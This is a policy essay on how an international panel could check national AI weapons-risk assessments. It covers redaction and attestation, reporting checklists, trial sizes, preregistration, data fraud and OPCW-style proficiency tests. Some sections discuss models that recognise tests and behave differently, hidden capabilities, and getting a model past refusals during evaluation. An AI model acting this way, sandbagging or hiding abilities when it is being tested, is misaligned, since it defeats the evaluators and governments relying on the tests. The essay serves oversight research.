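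A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what internal access can reveal. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one that less than doubled the pace of its research. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, although it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that describing the factor as about two would have been more informative than describing it as under two. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already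 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, so a reader without the private report could not have found an error in it. The same could happen with weapons uplift. Suppose an agreement restricted any model that doubled novices' chances of success, and State A's best estimate was a 1.97-fold increase, with a wide margin of error. State A could truthfully report that its tests "did not find a doubling", and State B would not know how close the result was. The panel could prevent this by requiring every filing to include the estimate and its range, neither of which reveals anything about how to make a weapon.

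### Terms for a panel

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. A panel would need at least the same rights, or State B might mistake a heavily censored report for a complete one.

Other terms were less suitable for reviewing a government. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. State A should not be able to withdraw a subject once a review has begun. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Britain's temporary loss of access to American models in 2026 suggests that a treaty right of access would reduce that pressure. Anthropic has since expanded access, announcing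 in October that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but a company that grants access voluntarily can also end it.

Reviewers who hold more secrets are also more attractive targets for spies and criminals. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

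METR already took careful precautions before that. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, background checks and practice interviews in which new staff learn to deflect awkward questions. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename. Staff must not confirm that they lack access to a model, because enough denials would reveal which models they do have. A panel that held the results of several countries' weapons-risk tests could expect much more capable attackers than METR. It would do better to read the most dangerous material in State A's own reading room than to build an archive of it.

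### Attestation

If State A won't let the panel see certain evidence, a third party that both sides trust could examine it and vouch for it, which is called attestation. For example, if State A withholds 300 transcripts about a dangerous pathogen, a laboratory in a neutral country could read them in State A's building and sign a statement that all 300 came from the released model, that the testers tried each question at least 50 times, and that the redacted passages contain nothing that contradicts the summary.

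State B would no longer have to take State A's word for these points, but it would have to trust that the laboratory was honest and competent, and that State A had shown the laboratory everything. If State A had deleted 200 transcripts the week before, an honest laboratory could accurately report that it had read the remaining 300 and might not know that any were missing.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication also lets outsiders notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI,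 where much of the evidence is safe to publish. With weapons tests, other cleared scientists would have to do the checking that the public can't.

This distinction suggests that the panel should ask an attester factual questions, such as how many times the testers tried each question, and weigh the answers itself. If the panel asks whether the testers tried hard enough, the attester makes a judgment that the panel should make. METR's November assessment was partly an attestation of this second kind, because readers had to accept its interpretation of evidence they couldn't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team was not unanimous. An attester that gives opinions should also have to report disagreements within its team.

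State A and State B could each name an attester, and the two could read the transcripts separately and answer the same questions. If their answers matched, State B would have much better reason to believe them than if State A had picked the only reader. State A could also give the panel a cryptographic hash of its files when the tests ended. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. The panel would learn nothing useful about 300 long transcripts from the hash, but the attesters could recompute it to confirm that State A hadn't edited them since. The hash wouldn't show whether State A had left out some transcripts before computing it. For the attesters to detect that, State A would have to register its planned tests before running them, which would tell the attesters how many transcripts to expect.

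## Can reviewers who see only documents catch weak testing?

State A might also turn away the attesters and give the panel only written reports. The reviewers would then have to judge the tests from State A's own description of them. Some weaknesses, such as a trial with only 20 volunteers, are obvious from a description. Others, such as invented results, may leave no trace. This makes it much easier to show from documents that testing was too weak to support a conclusion than to show that it was strong enough.

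### Where each fault becomes visible

The table lists seven faults that could make a national assessment unreliable. The third column gives the lowest level of access at which a competent reviewer would usually notice each fault. The levels range from a public summary to raw data and interviews.

| Fault | Example | Lowest access that usually shows it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant tasks | A textbook quiz serves as evidence about laboratory work | Redacted report, if it describes the tasks | Whether secret questions match a realistic route to a weapon |
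| Low elicitation effort | Testers ask each question once, bluntly | Redacted report, if it lists prompts, tools and attempts | Whether the testers really did what the list describes |
| Too few participants | 20 volunteers | Public summary | Very little |
| Missing human baseline | A score of 60%, with no human score to compare it with | Public summary | Whether the people in a reported baseline were suitable and made an effort |
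| Selective reporting | The evaluator runs three trials and files one | Public summary, if the panel already has a list of planned tests | Trials that nobody registered |
| Model behaves differently when tested | The model recognises a test and answers badly | Raw transcripts, sometimes | Recognition that the model never puts into words |
| Fabrication | Some of the volunteers never existed | Participant data, sometimes | Careful inventions |

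A document-only team could catch irrelevant tasks, low effort, small trials and missing baselines if State A had to describe its tests in detail. It would have little chance of catching fabrication or a model that hides what it can do.

A missing baseline can distort a finding in either direction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote attack plans with either a model or only ordinary internet access. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the internet-only plans for radiological weapons alone. A summary that reported only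 the quality of the instructions would have made the model look more dangerous than the comparison did.

Gupta and colleagues also complain that uplift studies are hard to compare because each one defines "non-expert", the baseline and the rule for declaring uplift differently. They set all three in advance. In biology, for instance, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. A reviewer can check rules like these on paper, and should be suspicious of an assessment that omits them.

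### A checklist for reports: STREAM

A reviewer can only criticise a test that the report describes, so the panel would need a rule about what every report must contain. The closest existing model is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups and was developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

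| Group | Number of criteria | What a report has to explain, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test had, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get the best out of it |
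| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the scores are, and how many times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, and how the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria for grading depend on whether people or a model grade the test. For each criterion that applies, a report scores one point if it gives full details, half a point if it gives a stated minimum of detail, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company gets no credit for human scores that readers would have to look up in another paper.

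Under the standard, a report can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and still get credit. If the company must omit a detail entirely, it can publish an attestation from an independent third party, such as a government institute. For a national assessment, the third party could not be State A's own institute.

STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, not how good the test was. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. State A could get full marks for reporting that it had asked every question once, without tools, and the panel should still reject its conclusion. The panel would therefore need to check that the information is there and then judge the test separately.

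The first version also covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on human uplift trials, but a panel would have to write proper criteria for such trials and for expert red-teaming.

### What three company reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Two of the three analysts graded most of the tests separately, then settled their disagreements with the third. The companies could also comment before the paper came out.

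Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and seven by none. All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Results also varied by test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Gemini report's best result for any test was five of 19.

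The missing details could change how a reader understood the results. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. On one test, though, the experts had answered in a harder format.

OpenAI's report had a problem with a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggested that virology skills had not improved. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached a ceiling on the easier format.

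OpenAI had disclosed that it used the easier format, so a specialist reading the document could have suspected a ceiling, but couldn't have worked out the nine-point gap without rerunning the test. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report came out, so there is little reason to think OpenAI was hiding anything. A panel would probably see many cases where a careful reader can raise the right question but needs the national evaluator to answer it.

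Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Three reports from one season can't show what companies do now. Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for a model report from 2026, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a recent outside evaluation, is more informative in several of these respects. It compares an OpenAI model with PhD-level experts, gives the number of runs for a benchmark, and identifies which versions SecureBio tested and which filters were off. It aims to follow guidelines from another group, the AI Evaluator Forum. On an exercise about evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the result depended heavily on the version tested. A version without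 trained refusals set a record score, while the version meant for launch refused to take part. If State A reported only the launch version's result on such an exercise, it would have to say that the model had refused, or a reader might think it had failed.

### How small is too small?

A reviewer can judge whether a trial was large enough from three numbers: how many people were in each group, how many succeeded without the model, and how many succeeded with it. A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

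Suppose a trial has 76 people in each group, about as many as Hong and colleagues had, and 6% of people succeed without AI. Typically, about five people in the internet group would succeed. On a standard test for an increase only, the result would then be significant only if at least 13 people (17%) in the model group succeeded. Even if the true success rate with the model were 17%, fewer than 13 people would succeed almost half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the model would have to raise the true rate to about 20%.

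The table gives approximate results for trials of three sizes, all with a 6% success rate in the internet group.

| People in each group | True success rate that the trial would detect 80% of the time | Increase over 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | Tenfold |
| 76 | 21% | Three and a half times |
| 310 | 12% | Double |

State A's trial had ten people in each group. If its task was this hard, the trial would probably have missed a model that made novices five times as likely to succeed, so a finding of "no significant uplift" would provide almost no reassurance. A reviewer could work this out from the public summary in a few minutes, without access to the model, the questions or the volunteers.

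A panel might want more than 80% power. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If that effect were a doubling from 6% to 12%, each group would need about 520 people. A trial of that size would be nearly seven times as large as the largest public trial in a working laboratory, and few governments are likely to pay for one every time a company releases a model.

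An easier task would help. If half of the internet group succeeded, a trial with 76 people per group would have 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to about 71%. But easier tasks are less like making weapons, so the government would replace one fault in the table with another. Counting how many steps each person completes is a better compromise, because people who don't finish still provide information.

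Reviewers have a harder time checking a trial's size before it starts, because nobody knows the success rates yet. Hong and colleagues expected far more people to finish than did, and the specialists and skilled forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic. A reviewer would probably have approved their plan. The panel should therefore repeat the power calculation with the actual results instead of accepting the one in the plan.

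### The trials that nobody files

A large trial can still mislead reviewers if the state ran several and reported only one. Suppose State A runs three separate trials, each with an 80% chance of detecting the model's real uplift. The chance that all three detect it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. State A therefore has a 49% chance of getting at least one result of "no significant uplift", and it could file only that trial. Every number in the filing would be true, and the trial would be large enough to pass a check of its size.

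Companies in other industries have done worse. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A reviewer who had only the companies' published evidence would have struggled to notice.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers, before collecting any data, record their plans somewhere they can't alter them later. Medicine has practised this for years, with mixed results. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. Researchers had preregistered 93% of them, but the main outcome in the paper matched an adequate registration in only 79%, and only 5% had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to check.

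Bramley and colleagues also found many more results just inside the usual cut-off for statistical significance than just outside it. This suggests that some researchers tried several analyses, or measured several outcomes, and reported the one that gave a significant result. Medical researchers usually want a significant result, but State A would want a non-significant one, so a panel might see more results just outside the cut-off than just inside it.

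A register of AI tests would therefore need to record each trial's analysis as well as its existence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national institutes such as Britain's AISI host a secure register and review the methods before each trial begins. That would suit trials by companies and universities. But for national assessments, the institutes would be registering their own tests, so the panel would need a dated copy that the institutes couldn't change.

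### How many errors do reviewers notice?

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major errors of method and five minor ones into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

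Reviewers were best at noticing biased assignment of patients to groups. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, either in person or from a self-taught package, but it made only a slight difference. Schroter and colleagues conclude that editors should not assume reviewers will detect most major errors.

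The panel's reviewers might do better than this because they would work in a team, probably spend much longer on each case, and be able to ask State A questions. A reviewer also doesn't need to find every error to reject a bad paper. If seven people each had a 29% chance of noticing a particular error (the average rate for the first paper), independently of the others, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of them noticed it.

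That figure is too optimistic, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things and not every reviewer can judge every part of an assessment. State A's seven-person team had two statisticians. If only those two could recognise a statistical error, the same calculation gives a 50% chance that the team would catch it. More reviewers would also not find a fault that has left no trace in the document.

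Giving reviewers specific questions seems to work better than telling them to be careful. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which junior researchers learned to use an online tool based on a standard checklist for clinical trials. They spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process, which relied on more experienced people. But Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that emails reminding reviewers to check reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how complete the published papers were. It also found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

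An AI panel could therefore give its reviewers a form for recording, for every test, how many attempts the model got and where the filing states this. A blank would make an omission hard to overlook, but a reviewer would still need expertise to see that a stated number of attempts was too low.

### What raw data reveals

The best evidence on fabrication also comes from anaesthetics. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had a spreadsheet with each patient's data. For the rest he had only the paper and other documents, such as the trial's registration. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in six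 of the 373 without (2%).

The comparison exaggerates what the spreadsheets contributed, because the two groups of trials also differed in other ways. Until early 2019, the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. After that it asked for them routinely, but mainly from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Some of these countries also had high rates of false data, and Carlisle acknowledges that his own expectations may have influenced where he looked hardest.

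The change of policy in spring 2019 allows a fairer comparison. Before it, the journal requested spreadsheets for 5% of trials, and Carlisle found false data in 4% of all submissions. Afterwards it requested them for 65%, and he found false data in 29%. Most of the increase probably came from having the spreadsheets, because dishonesty among researchers is unlikely to have risen sevenfold so suddenly. Carlisle may also have become more practised at finding problems.

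Carlisle counted impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, as well as copied data, so "false" in this study doesn't always mean fraudulent. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be honest mistakes. He considered 43 of the 526 trials so badly flawed that he called them "zombies", and all but three of these were trials with spreadsheets. He acknowledges that the categories are his own judgement.

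The three papers he caught without spreadsheets show what a good reader can find in a document. One paper reported 32 results as numbers of patients, and every number was even. Another had 23 p-values (the figures researchers use to judge statistical significance), 21 of which were wrong. The third contained data and graphs copied from a published paper. A reviewer could apply similar checks to a national assessment and might catch a careless forger.

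More often, the summary figures looked normal. Carlisle tested whether the patients' average ages, weights and so on were suspiciously similar or different between groups. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 showed nothing very unusual on this test. The signs of fabrication were in the individual patients' data. In one spreadsheet, sequences of numbers repeated within a column, and the authors eventually explained that a medical student had made the data up. Three papers by the same authors shared some patients, with ages or heights altered, which Carlisle noticed only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

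Even raw data didn't always reveal the problem quickly. Carlisle noticed the student's invented numbers only at the paper's fourth revision. The journal published another trial before asking for its data, and Carlisle then spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet. He found copied blocks of data once he had sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

Bramley and colleagues later studied how the journal had detected bad trials in the last year of this period. They counted 35 that would have warranted retraction, all with individual patient data available. This is partly circular, because fabricated trials without such data may have escaped notice. But they also looked for warning signs in the papers themselves. The bad trials tended to have fewer authors, and each took place at a single hospital or other centre, but many good trials shared these features. A standard assessment of the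 quality of each trial's design didn't single out the bad ones either, since someone who invents data can easily invent a good design too.

The equivalent of Carlisle's spreadsheet for State A's human trial would be a row for each volunteer, with the time and result of every step. For the benchmarks, it would be the transcripts and computer logs. Access to this raw data would make fabrication harder, and riskier for the officials involved. But a government has more resources than a dishonest anaesthetist and could produce data without repeated columns, so Carlisle's detection rate does not indicate how often a panel would catch a determined state.

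### When the model recognises the test

The other faults come from what the testers did, but a model that recognises the test can mislead even an honest, competent evaluator, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Later work has measured how well models recognise tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Two of the researchers work at Britain's AISI. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing would score 50%. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

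These results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then change their answers. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and they took their examples of real use from public sources, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

Transcripts would be of limited help to a panel. Reviewers could search them for remarks about being in a test, but Li and colleagues cite research in which models that don't reason in writing made such remarks less than 1% of the time, though their behavior didn't clearly suggest they were unaware. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't know it was being tested. A reviewer who sees only documents wouldn't have the transcripts and would depend on what the evaluator chose to report.

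Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a score for how recognisable each test is as a test, alongside its results. A panel could easily require this, and a reviewer could use the score without seeing the test questions. A low score for weapons uplift would deserve less weight on a test that nearly every model recognises than on one that resembles ordinary use. The reviewer still could not tell what the model would have done if it had not known it was being tested.

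### What a pass is worth

State B would mainly want to know how much safer it should feel once the panel has approved an assessment. That depends on how common weak assessments are, how many of them the reviewers catch, and how many sound ones they wrongly flag. Nobody has measured these rates for AI assessments, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that governments file 100 assessments, of which 30 are weak, and that the reviewers wrongly flag 10% of the 70 sound ones. The other 63 sound ones pass. If the reviewers catch 30% of the weak ones, nine fail and 21 pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that an assessment is weak even though it passed:

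(0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.21 ÷ 0.84 = 25%

The table compares this with a review that catches 80% of weak assessments.

| | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak assessments that pass | 21 | 6 |
| Sound assessments that pass | 63 | 63 |
| Chance that a passed assessment is weak | 25% | About 9% |
| Chance that a flagged assessment is weak | 56% | 77% |

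Before the review, State B had reason to think 30% of assessments were weak. If the less effective reviewers pass an assessment, the chance that it is weak falls only to 25%, which would hardly justify the cost of the panel. If the more effective reviewers pass it, the chance falls to about 9%, which might be low enough for State B to rely on the finding. A fail from the less effective reviewers is still informative, because it raises the chance from 30% to 56%.

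The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors. This result doesn't justify matching the 30% figure with reading documents and the 80% figure with seeing raw data, because finding 30% of errors isn't the same as catching 30% of bad papers, and the rate would differ from fault to fault. A document-only panel might catch nearly every trial that was too small and almost no fabricated ones.

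State B's starting opinion matters too. If it thinks 60% of State A's assessments are weak, a pass from reviewers who catch 30% of weak assessments lowers that estimate to 54%, and a pass from reviewers who catch 80% lowers it to 25%. States that trust each other least would therefore need the most thorough review, but they are also the least likely to open their files to one another.

### The case for reading documents anyway

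These calculations treat the number of weak assessments as fixed. But officials who know that foreign experts will read their work have a reason to do it better, and this may be the most valuable effect of document review.

There is some direct evidence that people check their work when they expect scrutiny. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that the journal *Anaesthesia* requested the raw data from 68 trials without having pointed out any problems. For six trials (9%), the researchers replied that they had found errors in their own papers and wanted to correct them. Researchers supplied the data for 59 trials, and one group withdrew its paper without supplying the data.

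Bramley had no comparison group, so some authors might have found their errors without the request. The authors also knew that someone would look at their data, not just a description of it, so the result is stronger evidence for reading raw data than for reading reports. Still, a form with a field for the number of attempts at each question could have a similar effect on an evaluator who hadn't kept count, especially one who sees it before testing starts.

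A modest improvement of this kind would help a lot. Suppose the prospect of review reduced the share of weak assessments from 30% to 20%. If reviewers caught only 30% of the remaining weak ones, an assessment that passed review would have a 16% chance of being weak, instead of 25%. To get the same result without deterrence, reviewers would have to catch nearly 60% of weak assessments.

Requiring every government to report the same details, as in climate reporting, also makes omissions visible. Without a standard, State B can't tell whether State A left out its elicitation effort to hide something, out of carelessness, or because governments don't usually report it. If the detail were required, State A would have to explain the omission, and the panel could flag it without having to prove that State A did anything wrong.

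One objection is that a detailed form tells a dishonest government what to invent. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make superficial compliance difficult by asking concrete questions, such as whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key, instead of general ones about how the developer built the test. An official who answers falsely has told a specific lie that a whistleblower or leak could expose. That risk is real, but exposure is slow, and the risk won't deter a government that has already decided to cheat.

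Document review therefore suits honest evaluators who are short of time, money or skill. To catch dishonest ones, the panel would need access to the raw data, though it wouldn't have to examine all of it. It could read the documents for every assessment and examine the transcripts and participant data for one in five, chosen at random after the government has filed. If a government filed five assessments a year, the panel would have a 67% chance of inspecting the evidence behind at least one of them. Because the government couldn't know which assessments would be chosen, it would have to keep proper records for all five.

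## Could testing the national evaluators replace repeating their tests?

A form can show how many attempts State A's testers gave the model, but not how much more capability a better team would have found. Repeating the tests would show this, but State A won't hand over the model. State A's evaluator could instead take a proficiency test, in which laboratories or evaluators all examine the same material and the organiser knows the correct result. The test could use somebody else's model, so State A would not have to reveal any secrets.

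### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The OPCW sends samples from inspections and from investigations of alleged chemical attacks to outside laboratories. Only designated laboratories can do this work, and according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, they have to keep passing proficiency tests to stay designated.

In each test, one designated laboratory usually prepares the samples and another evaluates the answers, while OPCW staff coordinate. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) explains that the samples are usually materials such as soil and water, with four to nine relevant chemicals added. In the test it describes, the soil also contained a lot of fuel oil, which made the chemicals harder to find. Participants have 15 days to report what they found, and they must support each identification with at least two techniques. They fail the test if they report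 a relevant chemical that isn't there.

Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, describe a mistake their American laboratory nearly made. Its software matched an unknown chemical to an entry in a standard reference library. When the chemists made the suggested chemical themselves, it didn't match the sample, and they discovered that the library entry was wrong. The sample actually contained a substance that forms when mustard gas breaks down, so a laboratory that trusted the library would have failed.

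A laboratory gets an A for identifying every added chemical, a B for missing one, a C for identifying more than it missed and a D for identifying fewer than half. A false identification or a late report earns an F. Identifications also need adequate evidence. In the 58th test, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data didn't sufficiently support any of them.

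The table gives the grades from three rounds, which the OPCW published in March 2025, August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out the laboratories that helped run the tests and those that took part only for practice.

| Test | Laboratories | A | B | C | D | F | Share with A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 57th | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 24% |
| 58th | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 80% |

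The results vary partly because different laboratories enter each round and partly because some chemicals are harder to find. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 laboratories that reported on time missed the same chemical. The other seven found it, and only they got an A. One hard-to-find chemical can therefore decide who gets the top grade, which is a reason not to judge a laboratory on one round.

The OPCW judges a laboratory on its last three tests. The laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It also needs outside accreditation and must normally take part in a test at least once a year. If it makes an error, it must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter the next test. After a poor result, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its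 designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended.

Rival governments accept this system even though the OPCW publishes the grades by name. Laboratories from China, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States all got an A in the 58th test. Rivals also grade each other, and under the OPCW's schedule for 2026 and 2027, a Chinese laboratory is due to evaluate the 59th test and an American one the 60th.

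### Scoring a number

The OPCW's laboratories either identify a chemical or don't, but an AI evaluator usually reports a number, such as the percentage of tasks a model completed. Laboratories that measure quantities often receive a z-score:

z = (reported value − assigned value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the correct answer. The allowed standard deviation reflects how much error is acceptable for the purpose. Organisers usually treat a score between −2 and 2 as satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction as a warning, and anything further out as a failure.

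For AI, the material would be a reference model, whose ability on a set of tasks the organiser has already measured. Suppose its assigned score is 62%, the allowed deviation is 5 percentage points, and State A's evaluator reports 44%:

z = (44 − 62) ÷ 5 = −3.6

State A's testers measured much less capability than the model has, which suggests poor elicitation. But the score doesn't show where the elicitation fell short, or whether the fault was in the test software instead. In a joint exercise by several AI institutes, the models ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. State A's testers recorded failures on 56% of tasks, so if bugs caused 40% of those failures, they would account for 22 percentage points, more than the whole gap between State A's score and what the model can do. State A would need to find the cause and report it, as the OPCW's laboratories do.

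The organiser shouldn't base the allowed deviation on how widely the participants' results vary. The Royal Society of Chemistry warns that about 95% of participants will then look satisfactory, however inaccurate they are. Using the participants' average as the correct answer is also risky. If ten evaluators all used the same weak prompts and averaged 44%, State A's result of 44% would get a z-score of zero, and the exercise would not reveal the weak prompts.

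Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, advise against using a simple average when there are fewer than 30 participants, because it is too uncertain. They recommend material with an independently established value. That value's standard uncertainty should be less than about 32% of the allowed deviation, or about 1.6 points if the allowed deviation is 5 points. The organiser could achieve this with about 950 attempts by the reference model, such as ten at each of 95 tasks. This would address random variation between attempts, but not the possibility that the organiser's own elicitation was poor.

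### What an AI version could look like

The organiser would choose harmless tasks that need similar skills to weapons work, such as planning how to make a common medicine or finding the mistake in a procedure for growing safe bacteria. It would send every evaluator the same tasks and open-weight model, and set a deadline. Each evaluator would return a score, a description of its method and the transcripts. The tasks would have to be new in each round so that evaluators couldn't reuse old answers.

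*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) requires organisers to check that every participant's portion of the test material is practically the same. This would be easier with AI because copies of a model file are identical, although evaluators would still have to run them on comparable software.

The organiser could also include a model that can do almost none of the tasks. An evaluator that gave it a high score would probably be grading too leniently. Lenient grading could lead a government to overestimate uplift and restrict a harmless model.

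Models don't normally refuse harmless tasks, so an evaluator could do well in the exercise without being able to get past a refusal. To test that skill, the organiser could train the reference model to refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as baking bread, and see which evaluators still got answers.

Human uplift trials don't suit this format, because each evaluator would need its own volunteers and the groups would differ. But the organiser could send every evaluator the same invented trial data, containing a known amount of uplift. This would test whether each evaluator could analyse a trial correctly, though not whether it could run one.

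### Who sets the true value?

The organiser of a chemistry test can know which chemicals are in a sample because a laboratory put them there, but a reference model's assigned score of 62% is only the best anyone has got from it so far. If somebody gained ten points by improving the software around the model, as AISI nearly did on its hacking tasks, the assigned score would rise to 72%, and an evaluator that had matched the old score exactly would have a z-score of −2.

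An international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, ISO (2022), lists five ways to set an assigned value. The table gives a possible AI equivalent of each.

| Source of the value | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the organiser put into the material | An ability that the organiser trained into a model and then hid | Real abilities may be hidden in other ways |
| Certified reference material | A model that a trusted body has already studied at length | The value goes out of date as elicitation improves |
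| One laboratory's result | The score one leading evaluator obtained | Everyone else has to trust that evaluator |
| Agreement among expert laboratories | The score several leading evaluators obtained | They may all have missed the same method |
| Agreement among participants | The average of everyone's scores | Shared bad practice looks correct |

The closest equivalent to a chemical sample is a model with an ability that the organiser has hidden. The organiser could take a model that solves 62% of the tasks and train it to do badly unless the tester used a certain kind of prompt or retrained it. The organiser would know that the model could reach at least 62%, because it did so before this training. However, evaluators might become good at finding abilities that organisers hide and still be bad at finding the ones that nobody knows about.

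For ordinary reference models, the organiser could treat the assigned score as a minimum. In chemistry, a result that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low, but an evaluator that reported 75% for an AI model might have found a better method. The organiser should therefore check its transcripts for leaked answers and lenient grading before marking it down. If the method was sound, the organiser could share it with everybody and raise the assigned score in the next round. Grades for the current round would stay the same, since it would be unfair to fail an evaluator for not knowing an unpublished method, but a pass would need an expiry date.

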